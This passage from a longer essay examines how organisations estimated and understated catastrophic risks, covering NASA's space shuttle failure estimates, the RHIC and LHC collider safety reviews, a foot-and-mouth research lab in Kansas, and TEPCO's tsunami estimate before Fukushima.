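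Vaughan's account of the decision to launch seems closer to the truth. A reactor manager who hides a risk will probably have moved on before the accident, but a shuttle manager who expected the seals to fail would have faced the disaster the next morning, with schoolchildren across the country watching. It is hard to see why anyone who believed the danger was great would have accepted that just to launch sooner. The managers also defended their reasoning after the accident, though they had an obvious interest in doing so.

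The managers' sincerity does not entirely excuse them. They had heard a specific warning from the people who knew the boosters best, and they demanded proof that the launch was dangerous when they should have demanded proof that it was safe. As Jones points out, the rules they followed may also have been unsatisfactory. Reviewers for the National Academies distinguished "psychological" confidence, which comes from believing that one is highly competent, from "engineering" confidence, which comes from understanding the machine, and praised NASA's past success at building the psychological kind.

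Normalisation of deviance explains the plutonium studies less well. NASA had a record of booster failures and apparently told a contractor to disregard it, which looks more like strategic misrepresentation. The evidence for this is second-hand, and Apollo's success may have persuaded officials that statistics from unmanned rockets did not apply to NASA. Feynman left open whether managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect its funding or believed their own figure, in which case they had barely communicated with their engineers.

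### From 1 in 78 to 1 in 234

Before it could launch Galileo, NASA had to pay for an independent risk assessment. The contractor's median estimate, a realistic one, was that 1 in 78 shuttle flights would fail during ascent. The contractor still found that the plutonium aboard Galileo posed little risk to the public, and NASA launched the spacecraft in 1989.

Many people at NASA still resisted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) because they thought a full study would cost too much and distrusted the judgement it required. According to NASA, its administrator, Daniel Goldin, complained in 1996 that the agency had spent billions of dollars on shuttle upgrades "without knowing how much they improve safety".

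The first assessment of a whole mission, in 1995, put the risk at 1 in 131, with a range from 1 in 76 to 1 in 230. To save money, the analysts had left out components they assumed were unimportant. An unpublished analysis in 1998 gave 1 in 234. It treated the parts of the shuttle separately, so it was poorly suited to finding ways one part could damage another.

Analysts already knew of one such danger. In the early 1990s, they studied the tiles that protected the orbiter's underside from the heat of re-entry and attributed about a tenth of the total risk to them. By then two tiles had failed in flight, one after being hit by debris that was probably insulating foam from the external tank. Marshall managed the tank and Kennedy Space Center managed the tiles, and in 2001 Paté-Cornell and Dillon used foam striking the tiles as their example of a hazard that analysts would catch only by starting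 from the whole vehicle.

The danger also grew in 1998, the year of NASA's lowest risk estimate since Challenger. Benjamin and colleagues write that NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam because of a federal directive, and that debris strikes increased significantly from flight STS-88 that December. They estimate that the increase in strikes raised the risk of losing a crew by about 80%.

### Columbia

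On 1 February 2003 the orbiter Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the external fuel tank had struck the front edge of the left wing during launch and made a hole that let in hot gas during re-entry.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, whose report Vaughan contributed to, found the same failing as in 1986. NASA had flown for years despite known foam strikes, as it had with eroded O-rings, and had come to regard them as tolerable. According to Jones's summary of the report, the reforms after Challenger had been ineffective. Safety staff still depended on other programmes for funding, and the shuttle's programme manager was responsible for safety, schedule and cost, so some compromise of safety was inevitable. The board wanted an independent technical authority to take over responsibility for safety.

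NASA's estimates of the risk of failure rose again. The New York Times (2005) reported a rough figure of 1 in 100, when the shuttle had failed twice in 113 flights, or about once in 57. Estimates from full assessments between 2003 and 2010 ranged from 1 in 61 to 1 in 90.

When the programme ended in 2011, it had lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39% if the true risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

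### The first flights in hindsight

Near the end of the programme, NASA used its latest risk model to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, cited results from the newspaper Florida Today that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. Benjamin and colleagues, who used the published version of the same work, give 1 in 12 for the first flight. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, the NASA paper itself, describes an almost tenfold improvement in safety overall, with considerable gains only after the accidents. Safety hardly improved during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main sources of risk.

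These figures may be too high. If the risk of loss was 1 in 9 per flight and then 1 in 10, the shuttle had only a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, and the analysts built their model knowing how both accidents had happened. The first 25 flights cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 10 from 1 in 100, because 24 safe flights followed by a loss are almost equally likely at either rate.

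John Shannon, the shuttle programme manager, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". Many analysts have made honest estimates without being able to know the real risk. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments predict much lower failure rates than new rockets actually have, because analysts usually model a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already fixed.

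To estimate how far an honest assessment would have understated the shuttle's risk, Benjamin and colleagues removed from NASA's model what engineers had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that the actual risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, such an assessment would have given about 1 in 50. The managers' figure was 2,000 times lower than that. Shannon's defence can explain the factor of five but not the 2,000, since Weatherwax had put the risk at about 1 in 35 three years before the Challenger accident.

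## Laboratories that judged the danger of their own experiments, 1999 to 2014

Physicists who estimate the chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth can't check their figure the way critics could check NASA's against 135 shuttle flights, because nobody would survive to correct an estimate that was too low. The question of whether an experiment could destroy the Earth first arose during the Second World War, when some of the scientists building the atomic bomb worried that its heat might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and burn the whole planet.

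In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck recalled a conversation about this with Arthur Compton, who had run one of the project's laboratories. In her account, quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but the calculated figure was slightly lower. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

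Probably no one calculated Compton's figure. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found neither a probability in the Los Alamos analysis nor anything from which to derive one. The Los Alamos physicists thought it unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but they conceded a "distant probability" that a reaction might spread in a more complicated way and asked for more work. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists there, called ignition "simply impossible" in 1976. In 2000 he suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head". Compton probably did say something like what Buck reported, since he lived for three years after the article appeared and never disputed it. If Bethe was right that ignition was impossible, the figure was much too high. It was also conveniently just below the limit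 Compton had set himself.

### Black holes, the vacuum and strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had calculated the casualties for WASH-740, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A letter in Scientific American raised the possibility that the collider would create a black hole. In his reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned another hypothetical danger, called a strangelet, but said a strangelet disaster was "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider disputes, this attempt to calm people seems to have started the public controversy over strangelets.

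Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists from other institutions, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They dismissed black holes because gravity between the colliding particles would be at least 10²² times weaker than the nuclear force. Another possibility was that empty space might not be in its most stable state, and that a violent enough collision could tip it into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

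They spent most of their effort on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter rich in strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather electrons and behave like an odd atom. A negatively charged one would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing, perhaps until it had consumed the planet. That could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, their most stable form were negatively charged, and a collider could make them. Experts thought each of these conditions unlikely.

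Physicists could also look for evidence in cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing violent collisions for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth, and none has destroyed it. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives a chance of at most 2 in 10³⁶ that RHIC would upset the vacuum.

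For strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and has iron in its soil. If cosmic rays had ever made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there, the Moon would no longer exist in its present form. The limit this puts on the risk at RHIC depends on which collisions count as similar enough:

| Collisions on the Moon that count | Limit in the 1999 version | Limit in the revised version |
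|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion |
| Heavy nuclei such as gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

These limits cover RHIC's whole ten-year life. If only collisions of gold nuclei at RHIC's full energy count, the Moon gives no useful limit, because such collisions are too rare there. Jaffe and colleagues took the lowest limit most seriously, since they expected lower energies to produce more strangelets and thought iron was heavy enough.

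In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, written at the European particle physics laboratory CERN, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) pointed out a gap in the argument. A cosmic ray that strikes the Moon drives whatever it creates into the ground at great speed, and a strangelet would probably break up there. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and survive. Dar and colleagues therefore considered the rare cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas clouds that form stars, and each would eventually make a star explode. From the observed number of exploding stars, they calculated that the risk was at most 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

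That argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but not the millions of years a star takes to form, could be deadly at RHIC and leave no trace in space. Jaffe and colleagues thought this highly contrived, but they accepted that no limit based purely on observation was completely satisfactory, and in the end they relied on theory. In one model, extrapolated from earlier experiments, the chance of RHIC making a typical dangerous strangelet was about 2 in 10³⁵.

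### The expected number of deaths

In their 1999 version, the Brookhaven reviewers wrote that the two weaker limits from the Moon still left "a comfortable margin of error". One of those limits allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Kent suspected that the reviewers were confused rather than dishonest, and later suggested how the confusion might have arisen. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, the Moon would have encountered about 10,000 dangerous strangelets and could hardly have survived. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have encountered only one on average and would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain disaster but hardly any against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

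Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their own risk limit of 2 in a billion per year, running it that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the planet.

Kent also multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get the number of expected deaths. The limit from exploding stars allows up to 120, and the weakest revised limit from the Moon allows 60,000. He doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. He cited British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk of an event that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. A disaster that killed everyone would kill about a billion times as many, so the equivalent limit would be 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. When he also counted future generations, he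 arrived at 1 in 10²².

Kent was just as concerned about who had decided what risk was acceptable. The laboratories had consulted physicists, who judged the risk by their own standards rather than against a limit agreed beforehand. After Kent complained, the Brookhaven reviewers removed the phrase about a comfortable margin and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. But as Kent understood it, the US government had already authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

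Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. This was a poor answer, because people ordinarily compare risks by multiplying probability by harm. Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more careful defence, that an experiment is acceptable if its chance of ending human life is lower than an asteroid's, which is roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that a company could not excuse killing people by pointing out that many more die naturally. The weakest revised limit from the Moon would in any case fail the asteroid test by a factor of a thousand.

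The physicists' best defence was that Kent's calculation used upper limits. He agreed that the limits were compatible with no risk at all, and that the risk was exactly zero if current theory was right, so his figure of 120 deaths was not a forecast. He had shown only that the observations could not justify the experiment by themselves, although both groups had originally suggested they could, and he was right about that. Kent was not entirely an outsider, because CERN had helped fund his work.

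### CERN's second review

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would reach higher energies than RHIC. Dar and colleagues had warned that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for lead collisions at the LHC, which implies that their argument could limit the risk only to about 1 in 10,000 per year. They suggested stronger arguments, such as counting collisions between iron nuclei, which are far more common in space than lead nuclei. In 2003 a panel that CERN described as independent found no basis for any conceivable threat.

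Black holes had meanwhile become a more serious question, because some theories of extra dimensions predicted that gravity might be strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to create tiny black holes. Most physicists expected these to evaporate almost instantly by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had observed this.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, considered what would happen if black holes did not evaporate as Hawking predicted. Black holes made by colliding quarks would usually carry an electric charge. If cosmic rays made charged ones, matter would slow them to a stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. For the LHC's black holes to be dangerous when those made by cosmic rays were not, they would have to lose their charge without evaporating, although physicists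 expect the two processes to be closely related.

Giddings and Mangano then assumed that even this could happen. An uncharged black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, but a slow one from the LHC might stay and grow. How fast it grew would depend on the distance below which the extra dimensions strengthened gravity. If this distance was less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would not grow significantly within the natural lifetime of the solar system. If it was greater, the Earth could be in danger sooner, but so would white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop uncharged black holes made by cosmic rays. The trapped black holes would destroy the stars in far less time than the billion years or more that astronomers know they last. The stars' survival therefore rules out stable black holes for any distance above about 1.5 nanometres,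 which includes every case that would endanger the Earth. Wherever they were unsure, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

This was a much better argument than the one from the Moon, because it accounted for the difference in speed and did not depend on Hawking being right. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relied heavily on it and concluded that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". The paper also calculated that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth had already equalled about 100,000 LHC programmes.

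The second review was less independent than the first. CERN's management commissioned it, four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, and one of the four was Michelangelo Mangano, whose analysis the review used. These ties do not make the physics wrong, and outsiders could read and build on the published calculations. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

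### The chance that the argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano said in a talk at Oxford that it was less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that nobody should take such a number at face value, because it assumes the safety report's argument is sound, and readers want to know the chance of disaster when the argument might be wrong.

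The formula that connects the two follows from the basic rules of probability. Let X mean that the disaster happens, and A that the argument is sound. Every possible disaster happens either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, and never with both, so the total chance is the sum of the two cases. The chance of each case is the chance of being in it, multiplied by the chance of disaster once there:

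P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks excellent, so a reader estimates only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster even if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the slightly less than one in a billion that comes from the argument being sound. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the claimed risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

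| Risk claimed in the report | Total risk, with the same two chances of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1.001 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |

Under these assumptions, lowering the claimed probability from one in a billion to 1 in 10⁴⁰ hardly changes the answer. Only a more reliable argument would change it substantially. The formula makes little difference when the claimed probability is 1 in 100, but a large difference when it is very low, whether the claim is about a collider or an AI system.

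A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. The calculation by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one would be 0.3%, over a million times their limit on the yearly risk. Physicists have made serious mistakes about dangerous experiments before. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

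The collider debate supplied further examples of disputed or mistaken calculations. After RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only exist on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues treated this as a repair to the earlier work, but Kent had already argued in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the new calculation contained "a fundamental error". In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him for finding loopholes in the paper's first version. In 2015, Kent corrected a mistake of his own, having doubled the weakest of the Brookhaven limits.

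The hardest number to justify is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Most flaws in a safety argument would leave the world just as safe as before, since an error in a calculation does not make the experiment itself more dangerous. If that chance were one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example would be close to the report's own figure. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody really knows what value to use, and they offer their numbers only as illustrations. For the LHC, they calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Many physicists would find it obvious that the chance is that low, but Ord and colleagues thought it would be bold to assume so without an argument, and the safety reports did not give one.

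A second argument helps most if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for combining arguments in this way. But like the two pumps, the arguments may fail together, because arguments about the same particles usually rely on some of the same physics.

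### Agencies that approve their own experiments

American law left the decision to run RHIC to the Department of Energy, which funds Brookhaven and wanted the experiment to go ahead. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, contrasts this with how private companies are regulated. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act when a product or activity has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy started RHIC after one model in its own laboratory's report had put the risk to the whole planet at up to 1 in 10,000. With more than 7 billion people alive when Johnson wrote, a risk at that upper limit would be equivalent to over 700,000 deaths.

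The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 1 in 10,000 was a limit under assumptions the reviewers thought unlikely, and they had reduced it to 1 in 100,000 in their revision. But Johnson's point about the law doesn't depend on the number. The federal government is immune from most lawsuits unless Congress allows them. One law that allows them excludes agencies' policy judgements and offers only money after the harm is done, which would be useless if nobody survived. Another lets courts review agencies' rules and rulings but contains little about experiments. Congress passed both in 1946, before agencies ran large research programmes of this kind.

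Johnson argues that agencies are likely to misjudge such risks because of their own interests and because scientists are less objective about their work than they believe. He wants judges to hear challenges without deferring to the agency. Judges would struggle with the physics of strangelets, but they could ask who chose the reviewers, which assumptions the limit depended on, and whether anyone had updated the review. Johnson notes that Brookhaven had upgraded RHIC and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

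Laboratories that handle dangerous germs have a record of accidents to learn from. Johnson cites a 2008 article on the risks of this research, in which Michael Baram describes an incident at a high-security laboratory of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lightning and a cable that construction work had damaged combined to shut down the air-pressure system that kept germs inside.

### Foot-and-mouth disease in Kansas

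The Department of Homeland Security wanted to build the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, in cattle country, where scientists would study foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle and pigs. The department's 2010 risk assessment implied roughly a 70% chance that the virus would escape and cause an infection outside within 50 years. Its 2012 revision put the chance of an escape at about 0.1% over the same period. Assuming the risk is the same every year, the estimate fell from about 1 in 42 per year to 1 in 50,000, a factor of about 1,200.

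Part of this fall could reflect a real reduction in risk, because the department had developed the building's design further by 2012 and better containment makes an escape less likely. Changes to the inputs could also have corrected excessive caution in the first assessment, as happened with NASA's Apollo figures. The two totals alone don't show how much each change contributed. But even if the new design had made an escape a hundred times less likely, changes to the inputs and methods would still have to account for another factor of 12.

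The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed both assessments. It found important gaps in the 2010 version and considered the 2012 version's methods more conventional and better, but did not accept the 2012 result. Its reviewers thought the department had used unsupported and overly optimistic rates of human error, underestimated how much virus could escape, and mishandled how one failure makes another more likely. They concluded that the revision understated the risk and the uncertainty.

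At least some of the thousandfold fall therefore came from inputs that the department could not justify. After receiving an unwelcome figure for a laboratory it wanted to build, it adopted more favourable assumptions without enough evidence. That is more suspicious than anything in the collider reviews, where the physicists published the weak limits alongside the strong ones. But it does not prove that anybody set out to mislead, because analysts who believed in the new design could have chosen low error rates sincerely.

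## Fukushima and the tsunami estimate that was set aside, 2002 to 2011

In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's north-eastern coast. The plant's defences allowed for less than 6 metres. Unlike the Department of Homeland Security, TEPCO did not replace its unwelcome estimate with a lower one. It asked an engineering society to study the method, and was still waiting for the answer on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami of roughly the height the engineers had calculated flooded the plant and three reactor cores melted.

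### Three earthquakes in 400 years

When TEPCO ordered the first reactor in 1966, it planned for water 3.1 metres above normal sea level, based on a tsunami from Chile in 1960. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights at nuclear plants, and TEPCO used it to raise its estimate to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, the company then raised pumps and made buildings more watertight.

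The society's method started from earthquakes in the historical record. The Japan Trench, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another, runs along the whole north-eastern coast, but nobody had recorded a great tsunami from the stretch off Fukushima. The calculation therefore included none from there.

In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term forecast in which it rejected this reasoning. Its seismologists counted three great tsunami earthquakes along the trench in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, and assumed that the next could happen anywhere along it. Three in 400 years is one every 133 years, which gives a 20% chance of one within 30 years. Each earthquake would break about a quarter of the trench, so any particular stretch, including the one off Fukushima, would have one about every 530 years. The headquarters put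 the chance of one on a given stretch within 30 years at about 6%.

TEPCO had legitimate reasons to doubt the forecast. It was based on only three earthquakes, and seismologists disagreed about where the two older ones had started. In 2003 the headquarters rated its confidence in the forecast C on a scale from A to D, and a government disaster council later left the forecast out of its planning.

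### From the engineers to the regulator

After Japan revised its earthquake safety rules in 2006, TEPCO had to re-examine its plants. Its engineers calculated the waves that an earthquake like the one in 1896 would cause if it struck farther south, off Fukushima. Japan Press Weekly gives the results as 8.4 to 15.7 metres. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, with most of their backup generators in basements.

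The engineers reported this in June 2008 to Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division. They expected him to approve protective work, but in July he decided instead to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review its method. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, told a court ten years later that the decision was so unexpected that he felt his strength drain away. According to the press report *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), Ichiro Takekuro, the executive in charge of nuclear plants, had also heard the result by June 2010, but the board did not discuss it.

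It is normal to ask a professional society about a disputed assumption, and Muto later denied that he had meant to delay anything. But the society was not neutral. Japan's parliamentary inquiry found that people from the electricity industry made up more than half of its tsunami committee, and that the industry paid for the committee's work. TEPCO also took no precautions while it waited. In September 2008 its staff wrote, in a paper for a meeting with the plant's managers, that they could not completely dismiss the forecast and that tsunami measures were "unavoidable", and they collected the copies after the meeting.

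Another warning came from sand that researchers had found far inland, carried there by the Jogan tsunami of 869. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a government tsunami expert, asked a regulatory panel why its review had ignored this tsunami, and called the omission unacceptable. TEPCO did its own digging and, according to its timeline of events (TEPCO, 2011), found no sediment from the Jogan tsunami in the south of Fukushima prefecture. This was weak reassurance, since a tsunami does not leave sand everywhere it reaches, and eleven centuries of erosion and farming can remove what it does leave.

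In November 2010 TEPCO presented a new safety assessment at an engineering conference in Japan. It used 5.7 metres as the highest possible tsunami and concluded that the company had "assessed and confirmed the safety of the nuclear plants". Two years earlier, the company's engineers had calculated a height almost three times as great.

TEPCO gave the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, the 2008 results on 7 March 2011. The official who had called the meeting remembered it as polite and perfunctory, lasting 30 or 40 minutes. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck four days later. The tsunami disabled the pumps, the switchgear and all but one of the generators, a common-cause failure. The IAEA (2015) reports that more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes and that many still could not return four years later.

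### What admitting the figure would have cost

TEPCO's engineers had told Muto that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. A shutdown during those years could have cost far more. An earthquake in 2007 had stopped all seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the company's largest plant, and pushed TEPCO into its first annual loss in 28 years. Kazuhiko Yamashita, who managed the earthquake work, told prosecutors that executives feared being told to close Fukushima Daiichi too until the wall was ready. Courts later disagreed about how far to trust his statement.

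TEPCO confirmed much of this in October 2012. In *Fundamental Policy for the Reform of TEPCO Nuclear Power Organization*, its reform task force wrote that staff had feared that if they added protection against severe accidents, the plant would have to close until the work was finished, opponents would treat the change as an admission and use it in lawsuits, and people near the plants would become anxious. This statement was against TEPCO's interest, because evacuees were claiming compensation from the company at the time, although its new managers had reasons to blame their predecessors.

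The host towns' anxiety mattered because they had accepted reactors on the assurance that a severe accident would not happen. They would have taken a wall against a 15-metre wave as a sign that the assurance was wrong. Regulators had the same difficulty. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013), a sociologist's study of how people explained the disaster, cites testimony by trade minister Yukio Edano that the regulator had rejected international standards for emergency planning because adopting them "would undermine public trust".

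The same assurance discouraged anyone from calculating the risk. From 1992 Japanese companies voluntarily made probabilistic risk assessments of their reactors, but these covered failures that began inside the plant and left out earthquakes and tsunamis, probably the largest hazards in Japan. The methods for assessing those hazards were less mature, which is a fair reason for being slow. But an honest tsunami assessment would also have contradicted what the companies had told the towns, that there was no chance of a wave melting a core.

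TEPCO's researchers published a calculation of the tsunami risk in a 2006 conference paper. Reuters reported in March 2011 that it gave a roughly 10% chance, under the most cautious assumptions, that a tsunami would test or overrun the plant's defences within 50 years, or about 1 in 475 per year. Under international guidance, existing reactors should keep the risk of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Water over the defences would not always cause such damage, but to meet that limit, somebody needed to show that it would do so less than one time in twenty.

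### Collusion or a shared belief

Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which concluded in July 2012, after 900 hours of hearings, that the accident was "manmade". Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports the commission's finding that the regulator's relationship with TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture. According to the commission, both had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity, but the regulator did not make TEPCO act. In the 1990s officials had asked the electricity companies to help write the justification for not protecting reactors against a long power cut. The regulator also let TEPCO delay its final earthquake and tsunami review, which the company's internal schedule had moved from 2009 to 2016.

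The IAEA's report was milder, describing overconfidence where the commission had described collusion. According to NucNet's summary, *Japan thought major nuclear accident was simply unthinkable says IAEA Fukushima report*, plant operators assumed that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable", and neither the regulators nor the government challenged them. Both accounts can be true of different people. Someone who had never seen the 2008 calculation could sincerely believe that the plant was safe, but overconfidence does not explain why managers who had seen it let the company go on quoting 5.7 metres.

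TEPCO says 15.7 metres was never an estimate of what would happen. In *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the company had done a voluntary trial "by assuming severe conditions without reasonable wave source models". He said the engineers had borrowed an earthquake model from farther north because there was none for the sea off Fukushima, where no such earthquake had happened. He also denied that the regulator had told TEPCO to prepare for larger tsunamis. In the 2016 edition of its method, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers acknowledged that TEPCO had used the 2002 edition to set the plant's tsunami height and that the society's members had been criticised for it.

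Japanese courts have mostly accepted that the figure was uncertain:

| Court and date | Question | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | Must the state compensate evacuees for failing to regulate TEPCO? | No |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Must former executives repay the company's losses? | Yes, four must pay 13.3 trillion yen |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Were Muto and Takekuro criminally negligent? | No |
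| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Should the 13.3 trillion yen award stand? | No |

The Supreme Court based its 2022 decision on causation. A wall designed from the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept the water out, because the real earthquake was far larger than the one in the forecast and the water came over the site from more directions. The majority therefore did not need to decide whether the state should have trusted the forecast. One judge, Mamoru Miura, dissented, arguing that watertight rooms could have saved the plant. The Tokyo District Court agreed with him about watertight rooms and found the forecast reliable enough to require action. But the judges in the two 2025 rulings did not think the forecast had given the executives enough reason to expect such a tsunami, particularly if the only certain protection was to stop the reactors.

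These rulings concern whether particular people should pay or go to prison, which requires more certainty than a risk assessment does. If TEPCO's executives had given the forecast only a one in ten chance of being right, the probability of a great tsunami from the stretch off Fukushima would still have been 1 in 5,300 per year. If such a tsunami would flood the site and melt a core, this risk alone was nearly twice the international limit for core damage from all causes. Using the district court's damages figure of 13.3 trillion yen, the expected loss was 2.5 billion yen a year. Nobody knew the size of the damage in 2008, and not every such earthquake would have produced the worst wave. But even an executive who thought the forecast was probably wrong had good reason to buy watertight doors and move a generator uphill.

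### Counting core melts

Fukushima also gave analysts a better test of the industry's estimates of accident frequency than Three Mile Island or Chernobyl had alone. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Three accidents with a major core melt had destroyed or badly damaged five reactors, three of them at Fukushima. That is one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, or one melted core per 2,900. This count favors the industry because it leaves out the Leningrad accident of 1975 and partial melts at several early plants, including Saint-Laurent in France.

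The table counts accidents rather than melted cores, even though official targets are stated per reactor and melted cores would be the like-for-like comparison. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so treating them as independent accidents would exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

| Stated rate of core melts per reactor-year | Accidents expected by the end of 2011 | Chance of three or more |
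|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (international target for existing plants) | 1.5 | 18% |
| 1 in 20,000 (the 1975 Reactor Safety Study) | 0.7 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 (often cited before 2011, according to Downer) | 0.15 | 0.05% |

The record is compatible with the target of 1 in 10,000, though the best estimate is about twice that, or more than three times that if each melted core counts separately. The record is very hard to reconcile with 1 in 100,000. Stopping the count just after an accident makes the record look worse than it should, but even if the count runs to 2025, with about 20,000 reactor-years and no further melts, the chance of three accidents at 1 in 100,000 is only about 0.1%.

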